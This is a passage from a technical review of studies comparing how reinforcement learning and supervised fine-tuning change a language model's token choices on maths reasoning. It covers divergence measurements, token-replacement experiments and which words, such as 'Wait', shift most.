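These promotions are rare, but a single response can contain several. Fewer than 17% of positions have a JS value noticeably above zero after DAPO, so 5% of the high-divergence positions is less than 1% of the text, which could be as many as 25 tokens in a 3,000-token solution. Even three could make a solution practically unreachable for the base model, which would write all three less than once in a million attempts. With the study's sampling setting of top-p 0.7, it would almost never write even one.

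Low-probability promotions may affect accuracy when the promoted token begins an approach that the base model seldom tries. If the token only changes how a heading is laid out, the base model can reach the same answer without it. The DAPO model has both more low-probability promotions and higher accuracy than the SimpleRL model, and *Sparse but Critical* suggests that the promotions may contribute to the gains, but the two models also differ in several other ways. The study's token-replacement experiments don't isolate the effect of these promotions because they select positions by JS divergence, not by base probability. A direct test would block only the low-probability promotions and measure how far accuracy falls.

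### How much more does supervised training change?

*Sparse but Critical* trained its supervised model from Qwen2.5-32B, using five passes over 42,000 examples of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. This model had far more high-divergence positions than the DAPO model. At those positions, its top-$k$ lists overlapped less with the base model's. It also more often preferred tokens from outside the base model's top three and tokens with a low base probability.

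Zhang and colleagues give the clearest count. They use Lin and colleagues' three classes:

| Training | Unshifted (rank 1) | Marginal (rank 2–3) | Shifted (rank above 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| SFT | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |

At these shares, a response of 1,330 tokens, the average length at the end of one of their GRPO runs, would have about 3 shifted tokens after GRPO and 73 after SFT. The SFT share is close to what Lin and colleagues found for chat models, even though the two sets of models learned very different things. So you can't tell much about what a model has learned from a share of this size.

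*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 maths problems. For SFT, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept only those with correct answers. They trained one SFT model on solutions from Qwen3-32B's thinking mode, which include long reasoning, and another on solutions from its non-thinking mode.

On MATH-500, the non-thinking SFT model diverged from the base model more than four times as much as the RL model did (a KL divergence of 0.372 compared with 0.084), but its accuracy improved less. The base model scored 60.4%, the SFT model 77.2%, and the RL model 87.8%.

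The difference between the RL and SFT models was proportionally wider outside mathematics. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about things like format, the RL model's KL divergence was 0.019, less than a quarter of its value on MATH-500. The SFT model's was 0.283, about three quarters of its MATH-500 value. Both models had trained only on maths problems, but supervised training changed how the model answered unrelated requests more than RL did.

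In the same study, the average shift in a token's rank was 0.98 places for the RL model and 10.6 for the non-thinking SFT model. A few extreme tokens can dominate such an average, so a typical token in the SFT model may have moved fewer than ten places. For example, one token that moves 5,000 places adds five to the average of a 1,000-token response.

The study's most striking numbers come from two individual examples. On an algebra puzzle about the weights of imaginary objects, 15 tokens changed rank in the RL model's solution and 390 in the thinking SFT model's. The SFT solution is almost three times as long because the model keeps rechecking an answer it has already found, but length explains only a small part of the 26-fold difference.

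In the other example, a request for a resignation email, the counts were 14 for the RL model and 158 for the SFT model. Length could explain nearly all of this difference. The RL model wrote roughly 300 tokens, while the SFT model produced 3,120 tokens of repetition in addition to the rest of its answer. If the count of 158 covers the whole reply, it is about 4% of the tokens, close to the RL model's share.

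### Training method or unfamiliar text?

The contrast between RL and SFT could have several causes besides the training method. One is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. It was 50 times higher for SFT than for RL in the Qwen3-14B experiment and five times higher in the study by Zhang and colleagues, whose two models learned from similar numbers of responses (about 192,000 for SFT and 195,000 for GRPO). Neither study shows how much of the contrast would remain if the learning rates were equal.

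Another possible cause is the text used for measurement, since a base model may find the teacher's style hard to predict. The Qwen3-14B study offers a partial check, because it also gave the base and trained models the same questions and compared their internal activations. It reduced the activations to the two directions in which they varied most and measured how far their average moved after training:

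| Training | Maths questions | Questions that need no reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| RL | 8.5 | 36.9 |
| SFT, thinking | 19.2 | 38.2 |
| SFT, non-thinking | 21.4 | 113.7 |

On maths questions, the internal activations of both SFT models moved more than twice as far as the RL model's, even though every model read the same text. The teacher's style therefore can't explain the whole gap between SFT and RL. The size of the gap depends on the task and on the kind of solutions in the training data. On questions that need no reasoning, the thinking SFT model's activations moved barely further than the RL model's. These distances don't show how many output tokens would change on a shared text.

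*Sparse but Critical* compares the models' weights, so its results don't depend on a choice of text. With equal amounts of data and training steps, the relative change in the weights was 2.4 times as large after SFT as after RL for Qwen2.5-32B, and 6.9 times as large for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The learning rate also affects the size of this change.

If supervised training really does move a model further, the reason could be the lack of a reward, the lack of wrong attempts to learn from, or the fact that someone else wrote the text. *RL's Razor* (2025) separates these explanations by comparing four methods:

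| Method | Who writes the training text | Learns from wrong answers? |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The model itself | Yes |
| 1–0 Reinforce | The model itself | No |
| SFT | An outside source | No |
| SimPO | An outside source | Yes |

GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce reached the same performance on the new task as SFT and SimPO, with a much smaller KL divergence from the base model. 1–0 Reinforce uses only the model's correct attempts, so it amounts to supervised training on text that the model has just written, yet it stayed closer to the base model than SFT did. Learning from wrong answers therefore doesn't account for the difference. Comparing the methods at equal performance also makes it less likely that the SFT model moved further just because it had learned more.

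RL does not necessarily stay closer to its starting point than SFT does. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that language models forget more of their earlier abilities after SFT than after RL. But in a simplified simulation with bell curves in place of language models, SFT could cause less forgetting than RL when the starting distribution had only one peak. RL caused less forgetting when there were several peaks, a case that is probably closer to that of a language model.

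Unfamiliar teacher text therefore probably explains much of the contrast, mainly through its effect during training. It may also affect the measurements and widen the contrast, but the comparisons of activations and weights suggest that the contrast would exist without this effect. The evidence is less complete for individual tokens, because *RL's Razor* measures the overall KL divergence, and a small total could come from a few large changes or many slight ones. Counting the disagreement positions of a model trained with 1–0 Reinforce would show whether learning from its own text is enough to keep most greedy tokens the same.

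## Do the few changed tokens produce the gain in accuracy?

Reinforcement learning could improve accuracy through slight shifts in token probabilities at thousands of positions, while the few large changes only affect phrasing. Scoring two models on a saved text can't show whether this is so, because the text stays the same whatever the models predict. Researchers can find out with token replacement, in which one model writes a solution but another supplies the token at selected positions. They then measure how often the answer is correct.

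### Two models, one solution

The experiments all use the same loop:

1. Both models read the same prefix and compute their next-token distributions.
2. A rule decides which model supplies the next token.
3. That token joins the prefix of both models, and the loop repeats.

In the apple example, the base model might write "They had 23 − 20 = 3 left." The two models then differ greatly on the next token, so the rule takes "Wait" from the trained one. The base model continues from there and may well write "they also bought 6" without further help.

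The rule produces an ordinary base-model solution if it never selects the trained model, and an ordinary trained-model solution if it selects that model at every token. So for any two models, accuracy has to move from the base model's score to the trained model's score as the rule replaces more tokens. The informative result is how few replacements this takes.

The effects of replacements also depend on one another, because each borrowed token changes the prefix for everything after it. Dividing the gain in accuracy by the number of borrowed tokens therefore would not give the effect of one token on its own.

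### Adding the trained model's tokens and taking them away

*Sparse but Critical* ran this loop in both directions, using Qwen2.5-32B and the SimpleRL and DAPO models trained from it. In the forward direction, the base model generates the text, and the RL-trained model supplies the token wherever the JS divergence is above a threshold. In the reverse direction, the models swap roles. Each model answered every problem 32 times.

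| Test | RL-trained model | Direction | Tokens changed | Changes per response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Forward | 3.86% | 38 | 8.2% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Reverse | 5% | 29 | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Forward | 7.8% | 280 | 8.2% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Reverse | 10.1% | 173 | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
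| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Forward | 1.53% | 13 | 5.3% | over 14% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Reverse | 4.73% | 31 | 12.7% | under 4% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Forward | 6.47% | 230 | 5% | over 33% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Reverse | 9.89% | 181 | 32% | under 4.5% |

In every row, changing a small share of tokens moves accuracy roughly to the other model's level or past it. With 13 changes per response, the base model scored slightly higher on AIME 2025 than SimpleRL, but a lead of one or two points on 30 problems could easily be chance.

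The table counts only replacements that changed the token. The borrowed token is a random draw from the other model's distribution, and it often matches the token the writing model had already drawn. On AIME 2024, the rule replaced about 75 tokens per response with draws from SimpleRL, or 7.6% of the text, but only about half of these draws were different from the original token. With DAPO, it replaced 410 tokens per response, and 280 of the draws were different.

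*Sparse but Critical* also limited the number of replacements, letting the writing model finish alone after the first $k$. Accuracy rose steadily with $k$ in the forward direction and fell about as steadily in reverse, so on average the gain doesn't depend on one decisive token. But the first $k$ replacements are also the earliest, so these curves mix the effects of number and position. Making the same number of replacements at later high-divergence positions would separate the two.

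The base model's tokens in the reverse experiment were mostly sensible. Many would look interchangeable with the originals to a human reader, yet the solutions that followed were wrong more often.

Part of the forward result follows from the way the rule works. Suppose the rule replaces a token whenever $D(p\,\|\,q)$ is above $\varepsilon$. Let $P_{\text{mix}}$ be the probabilities that the combined procedure gives to whole responses, $Q$ those of the RL-trained model, and $N_0$ the number of tokens the base model writes. Then, as *Sparse but Critical* proves,

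$$D(P_{\text{mix}}\,\|\,Q) \le \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[N_0]$$

The procedure uses the trained model's distribution at replaced positions, so those positions contribute nothing to the divergence. Each remaining position contributes at most $\varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, the procedure becomes the trained model, so recovery must reach 100%.

At realistic thresholds, though, this bound guarantees very little. With $\varepsilon = 0.03$ and 950 tokens from the base model, it allows a divergence of 28.5 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, two distributions with divergence $D$ can differ in accuracy by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$, so the divergence must be 0.02 nats or less to guarantee a difference of at most ten percentage points. The actual divergence may be far below 28.5 nats, but the rule does not ensure this.

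The high recovery is therefore a real finding. The forward experiment shows that most of the gain does not depend on the slight shifts at the other positions, and the reverse experiment shows that those shifts alone do not preserve it. However, the two experiments are not independent evidence. If the slight shifts have no effect on accuracy, forward replacement nearly matches the trained model's accuracy and reverse replacement nearly matches the base model's, so each result makes the other expected.

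Switching between models may also cause some of the fall in accuracy in the reverse experiment, since SimpleRL with base tokens scored under 4% on AIME 2025, below the base model's own 5.3%. One way to check would be to insert the trained model's second-choice token at the same positions instead. If accuracy fell almost as far, the loss would have less to do with undoing the training.

### Selecting tokens by the direction of the change

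The JS rule uses only the size of the difference between the two models. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* compares several rules by how few replacements they need to reach the trained model's accuracy. In each case the base model draws a token, and the rule determines whether to redraw it from the trained model. One rule redraws when the base model's entropy is high, another when the KL divergence is high. A third redraws when the log-probability difference $\Delta$ of the drawn token is below a threshold such as −0.5, meaning that the trained model gives that token less than about 61% of its base probability.

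The study tested three RL-trained models on AIME 2024: ORZ and the DAPO model, both trained from Qwen2.5-32B, and UniReason, trained from Qwen3-14B-Base. Every rule matched the trained model's accuracy at a replacement rate between 5% and 30%. Selecting tokens by $\Delta$ required the fewest replacements, around 10% of tokens, followed by KL divergence and then entropy. Replacing tokens at random raised accuracy much more slowly.

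The $\Delta$ rule has an advantage that isn't about finding better positions. Because $\Delta$ depends on the token drawn, the rule can replace some draws at a position and keep others. In the earlier four-token example, with the $\Delta$ threshold at −0.5, it works like this:

| Token | Base model | Trained model | $\Delta$ | If the base model draws it | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
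| So | 0.45 | 0.20 | −0.81 | Redraw | 0.13 |
| Wait | 0.30 | 0.65 | +0.77 | Keep | 0.72 |
| Therefore | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.69 | Redraw | 0.07 |
| The | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | Keep | 0.08 |

A KL rule that selects this position would redraw the token every time. The $\Delta$ rule redraws it only 65% of the time, because it keeps "Wait" and "The" when the base model draws them. It also writes "Wait" 72% of the time, more often than the trained model does. So a lower replacement rate doesn't necessarily mean that $\Delta$ is better at locating the important positions. Testing that would require letting the KL rule keep tokens that the trained model favors.

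Average accuracy rose steadily, but some problems didn't follow this pattern. Some stayed unsolved at every replacement rate. On a few others, including one DAPO problem, a small number of replacements lowered accuracy before further replacements raised it. After reading some of these cases, the researchers suggest that the base model couldn't continue coherently from an unfamiliar token until the trained model supplied more of the text.

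### Pushing further in the same direction

If training raised accuracy by moving probability toward certain tokens, moving it a little further might raise accuracy again. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* tests this by extrapolating from the trained model's distribution $q$ along the log-probability difference:

$$\pi_{\text{extra}}(v) \propto q(v)\,e^{\gamma\Delta(v)} = \frac{q(v)^{1+\gamma}}{p(v)^{\gamma}}$$

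With $\gamma = 0$, the formula gives the trained model's probabilities. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the probability of "Wait" in the table's example rises from 0.65 to 0.68. The study applied the formula only at positions that the $\Delta$ rule selected and used the base model at all others.

It tried ten combinations of $\gamma$ and the $\Delta$ threshold for each model and highlighted the best. Because it chose the winners on the same 30 problems that it used to report accuracy, the average over all ten settings is a fairer guide:

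| RL-trained model | Its own accuracy | Plain replacement, average of 5 settings | Extrapolation, average of 10 settings | Extrapolation, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 52.6% | 52.0% | 53.9% | 55.4% |
| ORZ | 46.2% | 44.2% | 45.8% | 47.5% |
| UniReason | 54.6% | 53.5% | 54.3% | 55.8% |

On average, extrapolation beat plain replacement for all three models, but it beat the trained model only for DAPO. On Minerva, a set of 272 undergraduate science problems, it beat plain replacement in ten of twelve settings.

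In a simpler version, the DAPO model wrote the whole solution and extrapolation adjusted some of its token choices. Accuracy rose from 52.5% to 55.3% when the adjustment applied to 5.2% of tokens, and was 55.1% when it applied to 20%. Adjusting more tokens didn't help, which fits the idea that a small share of positions matters most.

In a simplified model of training, some positive $\gamma$ also provably increases the expected reward unless all responses earn the same reward. The model treats each response as a single choice with its own adjustable score, so the proof does not cover individual tokens.

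Extrapolation raises $q$ to the power $1+\gamma$, which sharpens the distribution much as lowering the temperature would. This sharpening could explain some of the improvement. If the base model's probabilities were all equal, extrapolating with $\gamma = 0.1$ would be the same as sampling from the trained model at a temperature of about 0.91. Running the trained model at slightly lower temperatures would show how much of the gain comes from sharpening and how much from moving further in the direction of training.

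### When the guide is also a larger model

Token replacement works with any two models that share a vocabulary, so the model supplying tokens can differ from the base model in more than its training. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* uses an 8B reasoning model to guide a 0.6B base model, so the two models also differ in size.

The rule, called a gate, measures disagreement by the cross-entropy $s_t$ between the two models at position $t$. The researchers first ran the base model on 500 grade-school problems and set a threshold $\tau$ so that only the top few percent of scores exceeded it. They also divided the average score above $\tau$ by the overall average to get a factor $\lambda$. The guide supplies a token when

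$$s_t > \tau \quad\text{and}\quad s_t > \lambda \times (\text{average score over the previous 64 tokens})$$

The second condition keeps the gate from selecting a whole run of tokens in a passage where disagreement is high throughout. With two choices of threshold, the gate replaced about 4% and 13% of tokens. Average results over six sets of maths problems were:

| Model and intervention | Accuracy | Pass@8 |
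|---|---|---|
| 0.6B base model | 13.0% | 36.0% |
| 25% of tokens from the guide, at random positions | 26.4% | 55.2% |
| Guide writes the opening, 25% of the length of its own solution | 25.7% | 58.4% |
| Gate, about 4% of tokens | 29.1% | 61.4% |
| Gate, about 13% of tokens | 52.4% | 80.0% |
| 0.6B reasoning model | 43.4% | 64.1% |
| 8B reasoning model (the guide) | 78.1% | 87.3% |

The base model did better with 4% of its tokens from the guide than with 25% from the guide at random positions. This shows that tokens from a stronger model do not all help equally. But at most random positions, the two models would have written the same token, so the replacement changes nothing. A random quarter of the text contains only about a quarter of the positions where the models differ. A closer test would choose randomly among the positions where the guide's token is different and make the same number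 of actual changes in both conditions.

Letting the guide write the opening also did worse than the gate. The 0.6B model still needed help later on, whereas in the Olmo-3-7B experiment a base model finished its trained counterpart's solutions as well as the counterpart did. The 0.6B model may be less able to complete a solution begun by an 8B model.

The study reports a recovery rate of 91% with 4% of tokens replaced, but the rate is 53% when measured by ordinary accuracy instead of pass@8. The 91% figure also depends on measuring the gap to the 0.6B reasoning model, which supplied none of the replacement tokens. The base model recovered about 25% of the accuracy gap to the 8B guide with 4% of tokens replaced, and about 61% with 13% replaced.

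With 13% of its tokens replaced, the base model overtook the 0.6B reasoning model, reaching a pass@8 recovery rate of 157%. A rate above 100% means the guide's tokens raised pass@8 more than the small model's own reasoning training had. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the guide's training and how much from its size.

The effect of model size is easier to see on a set of 50 graduate-level science questions. The 0.6B base and reasoning models scored almost the same, 22.5% and 23.0%, so training had produced hardly any gain to recover. Taking 5% of the tokens from the 8B model still raised the base model's accuracy to 37.1%. The improvement probably came from abilities that the 8B model had and neither 0.6B model had.

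The same study includes a pair of equal size, Llama-3.1-8B and the version of it that DeepSeek trained on R1's solutions. The base model's accuracy rose from 4.6% to 12.0% with 3% of tokens replaced, to 38.0% with 12%, and to 55.4% with 20%. The guide scored 64.8%, so replacing a fifth of the tokens recovered about 84% of the accuracy gap. This supports the idea that a minority of tokens produces most of the gain, even when the models are the same size, but a few percent of tokens was not enough. The larger share of tokens needed here is consistent with the earlier finding that SFT distillation changes more positions than RLVR does.

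A variant of the gate used the guide when the base model was uncertain, as measured by its entropy alone. It reached 65.8% accuracy with about 8% of tokens replaced, while the disagreement gate reached 52.4% with 13%. In contrast, *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* found entropy to be the least efficient of its selection rules. The size of the guide may explain the difference, because an 8B model is likely to have a better token than a 0.6B model at most points where the smaller model is uncertain. The best selection rule may differ between pairs of models.

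### Borrowing a token wherever the greedy choices differ

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* avoids the difference in size. Its main comparison is between Qwen3-4B-Base and a model trained directly from it with GRPO, with no supervised training in between. Its procedure, RL-REPLACE, also has no threshold to adjust. When the two models' greedy tokens differ, it uses the RL-trained model's token. When the tokens match, it samples from the base model at temperature 0.6.

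On the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts at each, pass@1 was 10.00% for the base model, 18.44% for RL-REPLACE, and 19.32% for the RL-trained model. RL-REPLACE therefore recovered 90.5% of the gain while taking about 4.0% of its tokens from the RL-trained model.

The 95% interval for the recovery rate, obtained by resampling the problems, runs from 77.0% to 108.6%, so the true figure could be anywhere from a little over three quarters of the gain to all of it. A larger run on the same problems gave a similar estimate of 91.7%. On MATH-500, the recovery rate was 106.6% for this pair. It was 88.6% for Qwen3-8B and 86.5% for Llama-3.2-3B, each paired with a model that the researchers trained in the same way.

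The improvement was spread across many problems. RL-REPLACE was more accurate than the base model on 47 of the 120 problems and less accurate on 4. Compared with the RL-trained model, it was more accurate on 18 and less accurate on 22.

The borrowed tokens affected far more than 4% of the text. RL-REPLACE responses averaged 6,217 tokens, compared with 3,248 for the base model and 6,504 for the RL-trained model. This may be partly because RL-REPLACE can replace an end marker like any other token, so a response continues if the base model's greedy choice is to stop and the RL-trained model's is not. The average replacement rate was lower in correct responses (3.96%) than in incorrect ones (4.67%), perhaps because the models disagree more on harder problems.

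RL-REPLACE changes two things at a disagreement position. It uses the RL-trained model's choice, and it stops sampling, which by itself could prevent some unlucky draws. To separate these effects, the researchers ran a version that wrote the base model's own greedy token at disagreement positions. They started it with "Alright", because every RL-REPLACE response began with that word, and compared it with a base model that received only the opening word:

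| Condition | Pass@1 | Share of the RL gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% | 0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35% |
| The same, with the base model's greedy token at disagreements | 14.74% | 51% |
| RL-REPLACE | 18.44% | 90.5% |
| RL-trained model | 19.32% | 100% |

Turning off sampling at the disagreement positions added 1.5 points to the effect of the opening word. Using the RL-trained model's tokens instead of the base model's added another 3.7 points, about 40% of the whole gain. This is the best estimate here of how much the RL-trained model's later choices contribute beyond the effects of the opening word and turning off sampling.

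The estimate is rough because the base model's score on these problems varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% across runs, so the 1.5-point difference could be noise. The total effect of the later replacements is clearer, at 5.2 points with a 95% interval from 3.1 to 7.6. The effects may also overlap, since later tokens might help more or less after a different opening.

Another control, run on a small set of very hard problems, replaced the RL-trained model's token with a random candidate from the base model. It produced no correct answers in 480 attempts, compared with three in 480 for RL-REPLACE. This is almost no evidence that the two methods differ, because three correct answers divided at random between two equal groups would all land in the same group a quarter of the time.

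### How much can 250 tokens carry?

Although four percent is a small share, it amounts to about 250 token choices in a response of about 6,200 tokens. Both models run at every step, so each of those choices comes from a model that has processed the problem and everything written so far.

An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so specifying it takes about 10 bits. If each borrowed token carried only one bit, ten tokens could in principle identify the answer, and 250 could carry 25 times as much information. A guide that already had the answer could insert "The answer is 204" and bring accuracy to 100% while replacing far less than 1% of the text, but this would not show that the base model could solve the problem.

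The RL-trained model doesn't seem to be supplying answers in this way. In the 38 successful RL-REPLACE solutions mentioned earlier, only about 2% of the replacements that changed the text were numbers. That is still about five numbers per response, and some of them corrected a value that contradicted the problem. Replacing words can also help, for example by starting a check just after a mistake.

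A high share of tokens from the base model is weak evidence of its ability, because much of any solution is easy to predict from what comes before it. Speculative decoding, a method for speeding up a large model, illustrates this. A small model drafts the text, and the large model checks each token and replaces the ones it rejects. The small model may generate most of the tokens, yet the output has exactly the same distribution as if the large model had generated all of them.

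The share of replaced tokens also does not reflect how unlikely each borrowed token was under the base model. A better measure of the help would be the sum of $-\log p(v)$ over the borrowed tokens, where $p(v)$ is the base model's probability for token $v$. For 250 borrowed tokens, the total would be about 229 nats if each had a probability of 0.4 and about 1,151 nats if each had a probability of 0.01, although the replacement rate would be the same.

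The random replacement control shows that the gain depends on which positions the rule selects. The control that uses the base model's greedy tokens shows that steadier decoding accounts for only a small part of RL-REPLACE's gain. Neither control limits how much information about a particular problem the base model can get from the guide, because they leave the guide's choice of token as a possible source of the gain.

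The opening word provides such a limit. "Alright" is the same for every problem, so it can't contain information about how to solve any particular one, but it recovers about a third of the gain. For at least that part of the gain, the base model must already be able to solve the problem once it is given the opening word.

The later replacements need a different test, such as showing the RL-trained model only the last fifty tokens, without the problem. The model could still supply tokens that reflect general habits, such as checking a total, but it would have much less chance to solve the problem itself. If most of the gain remained, the replacements would look more like general guidance, but if it disappeared, the RL-trained model would probably be contributing reasoning about the specific problem.

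The positions where intervention is needed can be predicted well from the base model's output, so most of what the RL-trained model adds is the choice of token at those positions. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* trained a small classifier to find the 10% of positions with the highest KL divergence, using only the base model's probabilities, the rank of the token it drew and the position in the response. Given one such position and one other position, the classifier ranked them correctly about 97% of the time on AIME 2024 and 98% on AIME 2025.

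## Which tokens change, and where in the response?

Most of the tokens that reasoning training changes are ordinary words and notation. Words that organise a solution, such as "so", "but" and "wait", make up a much larger share of the changed tokens than of the text as a whole. A given word may change in one sentence but not in another.

### Evidence for discourse words

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* presents word clouds of tokens that were frequent in maths solutions and whose rank had shifted far from their rank in Qwen3-14B-Base. "But" and "So" stand out in the RL model's cloud. The thinking SFT model's cloud mixes many kinds of words, including some that have little to do with the task. Word clouds don't show proportions, and selecting tokens partly by frequency favours common words such as "But" and "So".

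*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* gives actual shares. It sorts tokens with a simple keyword classifier:

- **Planning tokens** are words on a fixed list, which includes "first", "therefore", "let", "check", "but", "wait" and "if".
- **Execution tokens** are numbers, operators, brackets, other formula symbols and single-letter variables.

The classifier ignores everything else, including punctuation and most ordinary words. Among the tokens it can classify, planning tokens make up the following shares:

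| Tokens | Planning share |
|---|---|
| The base model's whole text | 1.9% |
| The 1% with the largest disagreement between the models | 14.1% |
| The 1% where the base model is most uncertain | 15.8% |
| Tokens supplied by the 8B guide during replacement | 33.3% |

Planning words are therefore about seven times as common at the largest disagreements as in the text overall, and more than 17 times as common among the guide's tokens. At the largest disagreements, the ratio ranges from 3.7 on grade-school problems to 17 on AIME 2025.

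The 33.3% figure probably overstates how strongly the replacements target planning. It compares words written by an 8B reasoning model with words written by a 0.6B base model. The reasoning model may use "wait" and "let" often throughout its writing, so its tokens could include many planning words even at random positions. Measuring its tokens at random positions would show how much of the ratio comes from the model's style. The keyword list also counts words that aren't used for planning, such as "first" in "the first half of the match".

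Tokens where the base model is uncertain can be found without the reasoning model, and they include at least as many planning words as the tokens where the two models disagree. Many of these words begin a sentence or clause, where several continuations are reasonable. Any change that mainly affects uncertain positions would therefore seem to target planning.

"Wait" is the clearest single case. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, the RL-trained model writes it about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 times for the base model. Part of this 19-fold difference arises because the RL-trained model's responses are twice as long. Per thousand tokens, "Wait" is about 9.5 times as common, but it still makes up less than 0.1% of the RL-trained model's text.

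### What the replacements are

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* also sorts the 9,099 replacements that changed the text in the 38 successful RL-REPLACE solutions discussed earlier:

| Kind of replacement | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Other content words, such as paraphrases | 6,794 | 74.7% |
| Into or out of formula notation | 1,074 | 11.8% |
| Adding or removing "I" or "we" | 434 | 4.8% |
| Numbers | 202 | 2.2% |
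| Opening and pause words, such as "Alright" and "Wait" | 190 | 2.1% |
| Section headings | 185 | 2.0% |
| Punctuation | 177 | 1.9% |
| "Re", as in "Re-examining" | 43 | 0.5% |

Opening words, pause words and "Re" together make up only 2.6% of the replacements, or about six per response, one of which is always the opening "Alright".

The largest category contains every replacement that didn't fit the others, so it may include some discourse words. For example, the RL-trained model replaced "So" with "But" 20 times, which no other category clearly covers. Moving such cases would not change the overall pattern, because the RL-trained model supplied "But" in only 5,361 of nearly half a million replacements (about 1%) across all 1,920 RL-REPLACE responses.

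Those replacements included 83,710 different pairs of base and RL tokens, and the 100 most common pairs made up only 16.9% of the total. The most common pairs included "the" becoming "we" (2,676 times), "Perhaps" becoming "Maybe" (1,309) and "So" becoming "Wait" (872).

Much of the gap between 33.3% planning tokens in one study and 2.6% pause and opening tokens in the other comes from what each study counts. The first study's keyword classifier leaves out ordinary words, which make up three quarters of the replacements in the second. If we count only the second study's 233 opening, pause and "Re" tokens, 202 numbers and 607 tokens that moved the text into formula notation, the share of opening, pause and "Re" tokens rises from 2.6% to about 22%.

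Comparing word counts in the two models' finished texts can also make discourse words look more dominant than they are, because changes in opposite directions largely cancel out. The RL-trained model moved the text into formula notation 607 times and out of it 467 times, so these 1,074 replacements would add only about 140 to a count of formulas. By contrast, it supplied "Re" 2,204 times across all responses and replaced the base model's "Re" with another token only 288 times, so most of that change would show up in a word count.

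These shares don't measure how much a replacement affects the answer. Changing "perhaps" to "maybe" may do nothing, while in one geometry problem the RL-trained model changed "DA = 0" to "DA = 6", which placed a corner of the figure correctly. Because RL-REPLACE acts whenever the greedy tokens differ, it also counts cases where two ordinary words were nearly equally likely.

Discourse phrases may be more prominent among the strongest disagreements. RL-REPLACE examined base-model solutions to 1,324 competition problems for tokens that the RL-trained model gave a much lower probability than the base model did. These tokens appeared repeatedly in stock openings, such as "Let's solve the problem step by step", and in premature conclusions, such as "So, the roots are:" before the solution had worked them out. This fits the high share of planning words in the top 1% of disagreements, although RL-REPLACE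 did not count how often each context occurred.

### How a small share can be a large over-representation

The ratio used for planning words, often called enrichment, compares two shares:

$$\text{enrichment} = \frac{\text{share of the type among changed tokens}}{\text{share of the type among all tokens}}$$

Suppose a solution has 10,000 tokens, of which 400 change (the numbers are invented):

| | All tokens | Changed tokens | Chance of changing |
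|---|---|---|---|
| Planning words | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Everything else | 9,800 | 340 | 3.5% |

Planning words make up 2% of the text but 15% of the changes, an enrichment of 7.5. They are more than eight times as likely to change as other tokens, but other tokens are so much more common that they still account for 85% of the changes.

Even a highly enriched token type makes up only a small share of the changes if it is rare. "Wait" makes up about 0.09% of the RL-trained model's text, so an enrichment of 17 would bring it to only 1.5% of the changes. An RL-REPLACE response contains about 5.7 uses of "Wait" and 250 replacements, so "Wait" could account for only about 2% of the replacements even if the RL-trained model had supplied every use of it.

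The same is true of the 8B guide. Execution tokens are under-represented among its replacements but still make up two thirds of the replacements that the classifier can label.

### The same word in different places

A common word may appear often among changed tokens simply because it is common. *Sparse but Critical* examines the tokens that the DAPO model wrote at high-divergence positions. They include everyday function words, words related to reasoning and pieces of equations, while numerals and operators dominate where the two models barely differ. "The" is among the most frequent tokens at high-divergence positions because it is so common, but the divergence is low in most places where it appears.

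RL-REPLACE shows a similar pattern. The RL-trained model supplied "the" more often than any other token, 18,123 times, or about nine times per response. A response of over 6,000 tokens probably contains more than a hundred uses of "the", so the base model must have written most of them.

The divergence at a position also depends on all the possible next tokens, not just the one the model writes. After "Next,", one model may favor "the" and the other "we", because one is about to describe a quantity and the other to calculate it. After "the sum of", both may give "the" a high probability. A list of words can't distinguish these two uses of "the", so it can't show which changes affect the direction of the solution.

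### Early changes and a small rise at the end

In *Sparse but Critical*, the average JS divergence is highest near the start of a response, falls through the middle and rises slightly at the end. The late rise probably comes from changes in how the model formats and ends its answer. The pattern appears with both DAPO and SimpleRL, and in a Mistral model as well as Qwen models. But individual responses vary widely, and many have large changes in the middle. After supervised training on another model's solutions, divergence is also highest near the start but stays elevated throughout the response.

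The RL-REPLACE responses allow a more exact count. With each response divided into ten equal parts, the share of tokens that the RL-trained model supplied fell until the eighth part and then rose slightly:

| Part of the response | Tokens replaced |
|---|---|
| First tenth | 6.0% |
| Third tenth | 4.4% |
| Fifth tenth | 3.7% |
| Eighth tenth | 3.1% |
| Last tenth | 3.8% |

Replacements were moderately concentrated at the start of responses. In the 38 successful solutions, 26.1% of replacements fell in the first fifth, compared with the 20% expected from an even spread. Across all responses, a quarter of replacements fell in the last 30% of the text.

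The RL-trained model replaced the first token in every AIME response. The base model would usually have begun with "To" (51.5%) or "Assistant" (42.8%). "Assistant" looks like a speaker label from a chat transcript, so in those cases the base model seems to have been continuing the prompt's layout instead of starting on the problem. Some of the early change may therefore come from learning the expected format.

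*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* finds a much sharper concentration among the 1% of tokens with the largest disagreement in each response. These tokens are most common about 5% of the way through, and by 20% their frequency is close to what an even spread would give. This is consistent with the RL-REPLACE counts if the largest changes come early and smaller ones continue throughout.

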